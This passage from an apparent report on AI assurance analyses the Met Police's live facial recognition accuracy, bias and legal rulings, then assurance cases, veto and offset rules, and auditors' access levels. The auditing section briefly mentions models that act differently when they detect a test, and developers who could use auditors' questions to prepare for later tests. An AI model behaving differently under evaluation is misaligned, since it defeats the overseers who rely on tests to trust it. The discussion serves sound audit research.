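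The second condition is weak, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83 per cent of their walks and everyone else on 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 5.1 per cent of the time, just above NPL's 5 per cent limit for significance. In the second run at 0.60, seven people triggered false alerts and none of them was white, although white people made 45 per cent of the walks. If everyone had the same risk, that would happen about one time in 65. Mansfield reports no significant imbalance, and my calculation is weaker evidence because it was made after seeing the data. But seven people are too few to show that the groups face equal risks.

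The match rates are probably also higher than those the police achieve. NPL photographed its subjects within a day or two of filming them, while a custody photograph may be years old. It told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Crowding also affected the results. On the busiest day, the software recognised people taller than 170 centimetres on 91 per cent of their walks and shorter people on 77 per cent.

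### One false alert in Croydon

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested fixed cameras at both ends of Croydon's high street. The Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walking past the cameras, 173 arrests and one false alert.

A false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean 78 false alerts among 470,000 people. With a watchlist of 17,000 images instead of 10,000, there would be about 130, or three for every four arrests. The Met avoided this by using a higher threshold, but on NPL's figures the software then finds about 790 of every 1,000 wanted people who pass, compared with 850 at a threshold of 0.60.

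One false alert in 470,000 faces is too few to fix the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 84,000 to 1 in 19 million. The Met's log for 2026 gives a better estimate. Its entries up to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or one false alert for every 270,000 faces and every 170 alerts. The first rate matters to a passer-by, and the second to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of them were wrong, about one alert in 43 would be false, which is much worse but still a small minority.

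NPL's test remains the better evidence on missed matches, because the log can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The log is much better evidence on false alerts. At the log's rate, NPL's 4,000 walks would have produced only 0.15 false alerts on average, even with the oversized watchlist. The zero false alerts in the top row of the table are therefore unsurprising, and they left NPL with nothing to compare between groups.

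### Eight out of ten

In the year to September 2025, the Met recorded ten false alerts in real use among more than three million faces, and eight of the ten involved Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met said the sample was very small and the imbalances were "not statistically significant".

That is hard to reconcile with a simple calculation. The London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* names three deployment areas with large Black populations, of which Thornton Heath in Croydon has the highest share, at 40 per cent. If every crowd the Met scanned were 40 per cent Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about one time in 80. The crowds would have to be nearly half Black for that probability to reach one in 20, the usual threshold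 for treating a result as consistent with chance.

This could happen even if the software recognises Black faces as well as any others. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, the software compares a Black passer-by with more similar faces, which raises the risk of a false match. The experience of being stopped is the same under either explanation, but the Met could investigate the cause by publishing the make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans.

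### Tests of other software

Critics and police also cite tests of other products. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police had trialled, using video it had collected for the Met. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant demographic differences at the two higher of the three thresholds tested (50, 55 and 63). At one of these two, the match rate ranged from 94 per cent for Black men to 86 per cent for white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Corsight's 63 is not equivalent to NEC's 0.64, because each maker has its own scale.

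The most alarming figures are for the software that searches stored images in the Police National Database. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes its false-positive rates at a lower setting as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* acknowledges the bias and says ministers have asked the police inspectorate to investigate. These figures do not measure the Met's live cameras, but they are a good reason to test every system separately.

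### What the Court of Appeal required

The 2020 *Bridges* ruling was about South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, of Cardiff, complained that the force had scanned his face on a shopping street and at a protest. The Court of Appeal found three failures. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the public sector equality duty requires. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the force of its duty.

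The court did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected the argument that the deployments were disproportionate. So *Bridges* did not ban live facial recognition. Its findings about South Wales Police's paperwork do not apply to London, but the legal requirements do. The Met also needs clear rules on who can be on a watchlist and where the cameras can be used, an adequate impact assessment, and evidence about bias. NPL's test supplies evidence about bias, so meeting this legal duty depends directly on technical assurance.

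### What the High Court decided in 2026

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was near London Bridge in February 2024 when the Met's system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest when he refused. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy and lost on 21 April 2026.

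The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes a narrow challenge. The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion to meet the standard of "law" that human rights law requires for interference with privacy, expression and assembly. The judges disagreed. The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or on specific intelligence about where a wanted person will be. It sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess its proportionality. The court considered these safeguards materially different from those criticised in *Bridges*.

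The claim covered only the policy adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. The court said it was not concerned with the technology's merits, and it refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the court said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". That remark was about the arguments the judges heard and was not a finding that the eight false alerts out of ten were harmless.

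*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also argues that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the judgment that the decision was set to go to appeal. For now, a lawyer can advise that the policy is clear enough to count as law, but would need to advise separately on whether a particular deployment is proportionate and whether the Met has complied with its equality duty.

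### The regulator's "reasonable"

The ICO audits how police forces handle personal data when they use facial recognition. It began with South Wales and Gwent (ICO, 2025). Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that both forces received a "high level of assurance". Essex received a "reasonable" level for its live facial recognition after an audit in November 2025.

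The ICO uses a four-point scale (high, reasonable, limited and very limited) to grade how well an organisation's procedures deliver compliance. "Reasonable" is the second-best mark and means the auditors found some room for improvement, while "limited" is a poor mark. An accountant could easily misread these grades, because in accounting the same words describe how much work supports a conclusion, and "limited" is not a criticism.

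A good data protection rating doesn't guarantee accurate software either. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) points out that Essex Police had paused its cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks before the auditors arrived. The pause is compatible with the rating and even counts in the force's favour, because an organisation with decent procedures should notice such risks and act on them.

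The ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The total is hard to interpret because the recommendations mix legal compliance with best practice, so one about a missing legal document counts the same as one about a better training slide. The ratings for South Wales, Gwent and Essex also can't be applied to the Met, which has its own staff, watchlists and procedures.

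### Five conditions from an ethics panel

In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises the Mayor's policing office, set five conditions for using the technology:

- the benefits to public safety outweigh any loss of public trust;
- evidence shows that the technology will not bring racial or gender bias into police operations;
- the police assess each deployment and authorise it only if it is necessary and proportionate;
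- operators understand the risks and know that they are accountable;
- the Met and the Mayor's office adopt strict guidelines.

An assessor can check much of the last three by reading documents and interviewing staff. The Met publishes its 2024 policy, which covers a good deal of this, along with its data protection and equality impact assessments. The assessor would still need to sample authorisations to find out whether senior officers ever refuse one.

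The second condition is harder to meet because it concerns police operations as well as software. More than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. Even perfect software would scan a disproportionate number of Black Londoners if deployed this way. The Met says it sends cameras where the crime is. That may be a good reason, but if past policing influenced which crimes were recorded, it will also influence where the cameras go, which NPL's test does not assess.

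As for the first condition, the Met reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot, compared with the same months a year earlier. Crime goes up and down for many reasons, so a comparison with similar high streets without cameras would be much stronger evidence. The arrests are better documented, but counting them doesn't measure the loss of trust that the panel wanted weighed against them.

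### The Cambridge audit

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge reached a harsher verdict in October 2022. Its researchers turned legal and ethical standards into a list of questions and applied it to three police uses of facial recognition: the Met's live cameras, South Wales Police's live cameras, and a phone app that South Wales officers used to identify people. All three failed to meet the centre's minimum standards. For instance, the researchers complained that outsiders could not judge whether the technology worsened racial profiling, because the forces published too little about the ethnicity of the people arrested. They supported a ban on police use of facial recognition in public places.

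Because the researchers relied largely on published documents, they may have missed safeguards described only in internal files. The audit also predates NPL's report by five months and the Met's current policy by almost two years. An assessor repeating it today would find more evidence and better rules and might pass the Met on several questions, but new documents would not resolve an objection to scanning crowds in principle.

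### The police's case and the critics' case

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) defends live facial recognition mainly by pointing to its results. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. In Croydon, the Met found a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. The Met also says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. To someone whose attacker is on the watchlist, scanning strangers' faces for a few seconds may seem a very small intrusion.

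The Croydon cameras scanned about 2,700 people for every arrest, nearly all of whom were not suspected of any crime. Big Brother Watch (2025) calls this mass surveillance that risks making London feel like "an open prison", and says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some of them may be under court conditions that the police want to check, so an alert can be correct and still not lead to an arrest. At eight deployments around Notting Hill over the August 2026 bank holiday, 129 of 221 alerts led to an arrest and 76 to no action.

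False alerts are rare, but they can lead to more than what the Met calls "a brief interaction". The South East Londoner reports that Thompson said officers held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. He was not arrested, so his case does not contradict the Met's claim about arrests, but that claim does not cover people who are held without being arrested.

The two sides also disagree about timing. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) opposes the Met's growing use of the technology. The reply from the Mayor's policing office, MOPAC (2026), quotes Garbett's proposal for a law restricting the cameras to the most serious and urgent crimes. Meanwhile, the Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

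The government now intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but lists what it leaves open, including who will determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each use, a question much like those the ethics panel raised seven years earlier.

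### Which contradictions are real

The 2026 judgment applied the reasoning in *Bridges* but reached the opposite result because it concerned a different policy. The 5.5 per cent error rate for Black people and NPL's finding of equitable performance come from different software used for different tasks. False alerts made up 87.5 per cent of the Met's live alerts in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025, so campaigners can accurately cite the first figure and the Met the second. The Cambridge audit's fail and the High Court's pass came at different times and used different baselines.

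Two disagreements remain. The first is over the Met's statement that the racial imbalance in its false alerts is not significant. This conflicts with the arithmetic unless Black people made up a much larger share of the crowds it scanned than of London's population. Data on who walks past the cameras could settle this. The second is whether the police should scan thousands of people to make one arrest, and the two sides could still disagree about that even if they agreed on every number in the Met's log.

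| Assessment | Question | Baseline | Evidence | Finding | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPL, 2023 | How accurate is the software, and for whom? | Biometric testing standards and NPL's definition of "equitable" | 405 people, about 4,000 walks | 79% matched and no false alerts at 0.64 | Group differences at the threshold now in use; officers' decisions |
| Court of Appeal, 2020 | Did South Wales Police act lawfully? | Human rights, data protection and equality law | The force's policy and assessments | Unlawful on three points | Whether the software was biased |
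| High Court, 2026 | Is the Met's 2024 policy clear enough to count as law? | Human rights law | The policy and how it works | Yes | Proportionality, the equality duty, effectiveness |
| ICO, 2025 | Do the audited forces protect personal data? | Data protection law and good practice | Audits of procedures | "High" for South Wales and Gwent, "reasonable" for Essex | The Met's own practice; whether the scanning is justified |
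| Ethics panel, 2019 | When may the Met use the technology? | Public trust, fairness, accountability | The Met's trials and Londoners' views | Only under five conditions | Whether the benefits outweigh the loss of trust |
| Minderoo Centre, 2022 | Do three police uses meet minimum standards? | Legal and ethical standards chosen by the researchers | Mostly published documents | All three failed | The Met's later policy and tests |

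## Combining the three kinds in one argument

Anyone deciding whether the Met should keep its cameras must combine six assessments of different questions. Engineers use an assurance case for this kind of work, a written argument that links a main claim about one system in one setting to the evidence for it.

### The parts of the argument

Supporting claims come under the main claim and together should be enough to establish it. Each needs evidence and reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A careful author also lists the known objections, which engineers call defeaters.

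The reasoning is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, give the example of someone who hears a knock and concludes that a friend is very likely at the door. The knock supports that conclusion only because the friend was due at about that time. If the friend has just phoned to cancel, the knock no longer supports it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a similar gap in a published framework for AI safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The framework based the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks on evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

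Several kinds of reasoning can fill the gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including comparative arguments, which infer safety by comparing the system with another, and risk-based arguments, which rely on a formal estimate of risk.

### A case for a triage tool

Burr and Leslie's main example is a tool that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse. Suppose a hospital in the EU wants one for its emergency department, where nurses now decide who sees a doctor first. The tool uses each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to assign them to an urgent or routine queue. The main claim is that it is acceptable for the hospital to use version 3 of the tool for adults in this department for the next 12 months, with a nurse free to overrule it.

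| | Technical branch | Legal branch | Ethical branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporting claim** | The tool puts at least 90% of patients who deteriorate within a day in the urgent queue, and at most 20% of the others | The use complies with medical device, data protection and discrimination law, and with the AI Act | No group of patients runs a greater risk than under the nurses' triage without a good reason |
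| **Evidence** | Old records: the tool chose the urgent queue for 570 of 600 patients who deteriorated and 300 of 2,000 others | Device certificate, data protection assessment, legal opinion, results by patient group | Results by patient group, waiting times, notes of meetings with patients |
| **Reasoning** | Next year's patients will resemble those in the records | The lawyer's facts match what the department really does | The results cover the groups that the tool is most likely to harm |
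| **Known objection** | The test left out the nurses, who will overrule some decisions | A court may disagree with the lawyer | Few people in poor health came to the meetings |

An ethics-based audit could supply some of the evidence for the third branch. In the legal branch, the results by patient group help the lawyer judge whether the tool disadvantages people of one ethnic origin. The ethical branch uses the same results to show how missed cases are distributed across groups, including groups that discrimination law does not protect. Burr and Leslie similarly let one equality impact assessment support two claims, provided the assurance case cites the relevant part for each. Sharing evidence saves work, but if receptionists recorded patients' backgrounds carelessly, both branches become weaker.

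Suppose that 50 of the 600 patients who deteriorated needed an interpreter. The tool missed 14 of them, while the nurses had missed only three, perhaps because they take extra care with patients they can't talk to. Among the other 550, the tool missed 16 and the nurses 57.

The technical claim still holds, because 570 out of 600 is still 95 per cent. The ethical claim fails because patients who need an interpreter would run a greater risk than before, and the hospital has no good reason to impose it, since the nurses could go on assessing them. The legal branch is also in doubt. Language often correlates with ethnic origin, so a lawyer who assumed that the tool works equally well for everyone must reconsider.

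The hospital can repair the case by narrowing the main claim to patients who don't need an interpreter. On the old records, that would have cut missed patients to 19, compared with 30 for the tool alone and 60 for the nurses alone. The hospital would then have to check that the patients left to the nurses don't wait longer than everyone else. Burr and Leslie expect this sort of revision and regard an assurance case as a living document that people may always challenge.

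### Four published methods

Burr and Leslie start from an ethical goal, such as fairness, and ask the project team to define it for the people and setting concerned. They treat a principle as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a mental health service may have to restrict a very ill patient's freedom, but it can still respect the patient's autonomy in how it provides care. The team then records what it did about the goal at each stage of the project, from planning to retirement.

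This allows for technical, legal and social questions, but Burr and Leslie deliberately don't settle how one goal should relate to another. For example, explainability could be part of the case for fairness, or the reverse, or each could have its own case. So a buyer might be unable to compare the cases that two competent teams produce for the same tool.

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, apply a later version of the method to software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They object to treating fairness as a statistic that developers check shortly before release. A developer can equalise two groups' selection rates by adding or removing people until the figures match. Such statistics also tend to cover only the people the software makes predictions about, not the clinicians who work with it.

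In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York fix more of the structure in advance. They call a use of AI ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Assessors list the benefits for each affected group, then the remaining risks of harm, then the limits on people's autonomy, such as manipulation or the lack of any way to stop the machine. Justice sits above these three and concerns whether they are distributed equitably. Transparency supports all the others, because people need enough accurate information to check the claims.

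Porter and colleagues leave out responsibility, including legal liability for accidents, which they think needs a separate argument. They also admit that there is no settled way to measure psychological harm or lost autonomy. Much depends on the word "reasonably". In their hypothetical robot taxi service, human drivers may lose their jobs and receive retraining. If the drivers still object, the method provides for a discussion with everyone affected, perhaps with an ethicist to stop the most powerful from dominating it, but it has no test of whether the objection is reasonable.

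The York group's later method, described in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), starts from safety. The argument is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded, which means it considers safety alongside issues such as privacy and equity, combines technical and social evidence, and follows established safety practice. It covers the whole system, which suits a triage tool whose safety depends on nurses and queues as well as software. But its main claim is about safety, so a hospital would still need a separate argument that using the tool is lawful.

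Kapusta, Jin and colleagues wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) for the US Department of Defense, which wants to put AI into service faster. Every assurance case has the same top-level claim, that the system will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks" as long as it is in service and used within its limits. A harmless system that doesn't work therefore does not satisfy this claim. Test results, security reports, legal reviews and ethics documents all go into one case, so developers don't have to repeat the same tests for different offices. However, the framework sets no limits for performance or risk, and each project draws up its own procedure for accepting the case. The framework also counts both injury to people and damage to a military mission as harms, but does not explain how to weigh one against the other.

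The four methods would treat the 14 missed patients differently.

| Method | Effect of the finding on the triage tool's case |
|---|---|
| Burr and Leslie | Depends on how the team defined fairness; the team revises the case |
| Porter and colleagues | Blocks the tool if these patients bear more risk and gain little or nothing |
| Habli and colleagues | Counts as a hazard to some patients and as a question of equity |
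| Kapusta and colleagues | Depends on whether those who must accept the case find the risk unacceptable |

### Three claims at 95 per cent

Suppose each branch of the hospital's case is 95 per cent likely to be true. The probability that all three are true depends on how they are related.

Each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If no two of them can be false together, the chances add up to 15 per cent, which leaves 85 per cent for all three being true. If they are always false together, the chance that anything is wrong is only 5 per cent, and all three are true with a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is close to the bottom of the range. For *n* claims with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the limits are

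1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*,

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative.

Real cases have many more than three claims. If 20 independent claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is about 0.36. The three branches could also be true without establishing the main claim, perhaps because everyone forgot a whole type of risk. If the probability of this is 0.10, the lower limit falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

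Shared evidence tends to make claims hold or fail together, which moves the result towards the upper limit. But it also means that one bad set of records could undermine all three branches.

Many people have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case. The computer scientist John Rushby (2017) notes that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 such proposals and showed that the methods can give implausible results. Rushby also explains that a number would be useful because an aviation guideline sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for the least critical of its four levels, and nobody has a good measure of how much confidence the other 45 would add.

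### Numbers for moral claims

A probability suits the claim about the triage tool's detection rate because results from more patients could prove the claim wrong. Over many such claims, an assessor who says "95 per cent" should be right about 95 per cent of the time. The legal claim is partly similar because it predicts how a court would rule, but few hospital tools end up in court to test such predictions.

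The hospital cannot use later events to check whether it was fair to let patients who need an interpreter run a greater risk. One ethicist might feel nearly certain and write down 0.95 while a colleague writes down 0.3, and no record of past results would show which of them to believe. Multiplying either number by the technical and legal figures would also make a disagreement about values look like a shortage of data, which the hospital might then try to fix with another test.

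The hospital can still measure the facts in its ethical branch, such as waiting times and missed cases. It should state the moral judgement in words and record who disagrees. Burr and Leslie leave open how to use probabilistic evidence in an ethical case, and whether the safety principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable also applies to ethical cases.

### Veto or offset

Once the branches are complete, the assessors need a rule for reaching a verdict. They can use a veto rule, which means rejecting the system if any branch fails, or an offset rule, which lets a strong branch make up for a weak one. Suppose they give the triage tool 9 out of 10 on the technical branch, 9 on the legal branch and 3 on the ethical branch, and require an average of 7. The tool passes, so better results for most patients have made up for the extra missed cases among those who need an interpreter.

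A veto is easy to defend for legal requirements, because no court would accept a tool's accuracy as an excuse for a missing device certificate. It also suits conditions that protect a minority from being outvoted, such as a limit on the risk that any one person may bear. Missing evidence calls for a veto as well, because a hospital that has never checked its data protection can't make up for that with a higher detection rate.

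But a veto can also keep out good systems. If each branch wrongly fails a good tool 5 per cent of the time, the three together will reject up to 15 per cent of good tools. The existing practice usually isn't tested. The nurses missed 60 of the 600 patients, twice as many as the tool, but did not have to provide an assurance case. If the hospital could not exempt patients who need an interpreter, a veto on their behalf would leave more patients in danger overall.

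Offsetting a loss with a gain makes most sense when the same people experience both. Patients might gladly wait three more minutes for a more reliable assessment, and a hospital can reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Offsetting is much harder to defend when one group benefits and another bears the risk.

Porter and colleagues use both rules, one after the other. They first rule out any arrangement in which a group bears risk and gets no benefit, gets only a minimal benefit without compensation, or has its autonomy unduly limited. If the designers can't remove the problem, the system should not go into use. After this step, the assessors weigh what remains, including whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. This order is sensible, and HSE treats industrial risk in a similar way, first setting an upper limit and then comparing costs and benefits below it.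 People will still argue about where the veto applies. For example, patients who need an interpreter may gain a little from a shorter queue, and the method does not define how small a benefit must be to count as "minimal".

### Confirmation bias

People who write assurance cases start with the conclusion and then look for support, so they may be tempted to overlook everything else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases for the most advanced models have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, from the first design until the system's retirement. They think the problem is that AI developers mostly write their safety cases just before release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development,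 and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument for safety.

They are probably right about good practice, but they are not neutral, because they work at York, where researchers developed a standard notation for safety cases in the 1990s. Starting earlier doesn't remove the bias, because a team that has spent three years building a system has strong reasons to believe in it.

Some writers on AI safety therefore want reviewers to read a "risk case" as well, which is an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history is weak evidence about whether an opposing team would find mistakes. The aviation guideline that Rushby describes has a milder remedy. For the most critical software, it requires independence for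 33 of the 71 objectives.

### Paperwork in place of safety

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", found that it had missed the key dangers, and said that writing it had become a "tick-box" exercise.

Burr and Leslie blame a poor assurance case on the culture of the organisation that wrote it. They also argue that a structured case makes a weak argument easier to spot, which should discourage companies from using one for ethics washing. But a hospital can read a supplier's assurance case much more easily than it can observe the supplier's culture, and it most needs a reliable document when that culture is bad. A clear argument also helps only if somebody competent reads it. Burr and Leslie worry that automated documentation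 could overwhelm readers with paperwork while developers stop thinking about what they are building.

They have a better answer to the complaint that the method is too demanding for small organisations, which is that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A team with a low-risk project might use the method only to guide its discussions, and keep a short record of them.

### Risks that cross the branches

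The three branches can easily end up with three separate teams that never talk to each other. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. The security testers look for familiar software flaws and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither notices that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding misleading images to its sensors.

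In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the engineering firm Synoptix calls these gaps "risk silos" and gives the example of a security breach that introduces bias. In the hospital, an attack might corrupt the field that shows who needs an interpreter. The security team would restore the service and close the incident, and the people responsible for the ethical branch might never learn that the tool had been using corrupted data to sort those patients for a week.

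Synoptix and Kapusta et al. both recommend a single argument for the whole system. This helps only if someone is responsible for the links between its parts. A practical step would be to ask, for each piece of evidence, which claims in the other branches would fail if that evidence were wrong.

### Whether assurance cases work

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and its offshore oil industry followed after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Their long use shows that regulators and engineers find them helpful, but it does not show that they prevent accidents, because industries that adopt them after a disaster usually change many other things at the same time.

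Burr and Leslie describe the evidence on safety cases as inconclusive, for two reasons they take from Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. Safety cases are most common where accidents are severe but rare, which leaves too few accidents to compare. Industries also write them in very different ways, so it is hard to tell which part of the process made a difference. The Nimrod safety case clearly failed, but nobody can count the crashes that other safety cases may have prevented.

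Ethical assurance cases have even less of a track record. Burr and Leslie illustrated theirs with an imaginary triage tool, and Porter and colleagues used an imaginary taxi service. Porter and colleagues would consider their method successful if people can apply it in practice, it finds problems that other methods miss, and it leads to changes that make a system's effects more equitable.

Researchers could test the second of these fairly soon. They could plant the same ten flaws in an assurance case and in a set of separate reports for a triage tool, give each version to half the reviewers, and count how many flaws each group finds.

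## Who gives the assurance, and with what access

Such an experiment would test the reviewers as well as the documents. A reviewer who has never worked in an emergency department may miss a flaw that a nurse would spot. A reviewer who never sees the test records can't notice that half of them are missing. One who hopes for more work from the hospital may find a serious flaw and call it minor. Readers can't easily tell these failures apart, because each produces a favourable report.

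### Competence, access and independence

The firm that tests the X-ray program needs statisticians and radiologists as well as programmers. It needs access to the program and the films, and must be free to choose which films to use. It must also be able to report a bad result. A second firm can check its honesty by repeating the test.

A legal assessor needs to know the law where the hospital uses the program, and enough statistics to question convenient assumptions. The most useful evidence is often in contracts, instructions and staff habits, as the SCHUFA case showed. Independence is difficult for lawyers because a lawyer who advises a company normally owes it loyalty and confidentiality. A company can also ask several lawyers for an opinion and publish only the most favourable.

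An ethics panel needs people who can reason about values, people who know the work, and someone skilled at interviewing. To judge whether some patients should wait longer so that others can be seen sooner, the panel needs access to the patients, which can be hard to get. Access to the model's inner workings would add little. In the hiring example, only the retailer knows whom its tool rejected, so the panel needs the retailer's help to interview those applicants. Independence matters even more here than in technical work, because nobody can check the panel's honesty by rerunning a moral judgement. Yet a client who wants ethics washing can often choose the panel, the principles and whether to publish.

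### Outputs, internals and documents

Suppose that 300 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the testing firm's sample belonged to patients whom doctors had already treated. Their films show a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The program marks all 300 of these films and 76 of the other 100, so it still detects 376 of the 400, or 94 per cent. But it has partly learned to recognise drains, and it detects only 76 per cent of the collapsed lungs in untreated patients, whom the hospital bought it to find.

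A tester who sees only the program's outputs can discover this by counting the two groups separately, but must first think to check for drains. A tester who can examine the model itself may notice that its scores depend heavily on the part of the film where the drain is. The supplier's records might show the cause, for instance that most patients with collapsed lungs in the training data had drains.

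*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for auditors' access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the assessor can use | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Error rates, and failures that testers think of looking for |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible answer | A more efficient search for failures |
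| White-box | The whole model, with freedom to retrain it | Stronger attacks, evidence of how the model reaches its answers, and hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | The causes of faults, and how the developer dealt with risks |

White-box access lets the tester calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and so search for failures systematically instead of guessing. With a chatbot, the tester can also briefly retrain the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

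Black-box testers also can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

Companies have argued for less access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more careful case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves.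 An assessor who had only documents would indeed know very little about the system's error rate. But test outputs show how the system behaves in practice only if the tested version is the one in use and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) supports Casper and colleagues on the limits of black-box testing. It notes that testers can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs by sampling, so their results depend on how skilfully they draw out a model's abilities. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

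The terms for levels of access no longer have consistent meanings. For Casper and colleagues, retraining requires white-box access, but *Expanding External Access* includes some retraining in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw, because readers can't work that out from the term "grey-box access" alone.

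In the typical cases *AI Forensics* describes, the model's owner has white-box access, a company using someone else's model has grey-box access, and an outside regulator who arrives after an accident has black-box access. The most independent people therefore tend to have the least access, unless a contract or the law gives them more, as EU law does for notified bodies.

Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. This doesn't stop the developer from seeing the auditor's questions and using them to prepare for the next test, so a secure environment has to protect both the weights and the questions. OpenMined, a maker of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic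 and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in use.

### Auditing a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Access and time | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
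|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs of several versions, a few documents; weeks | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hides |
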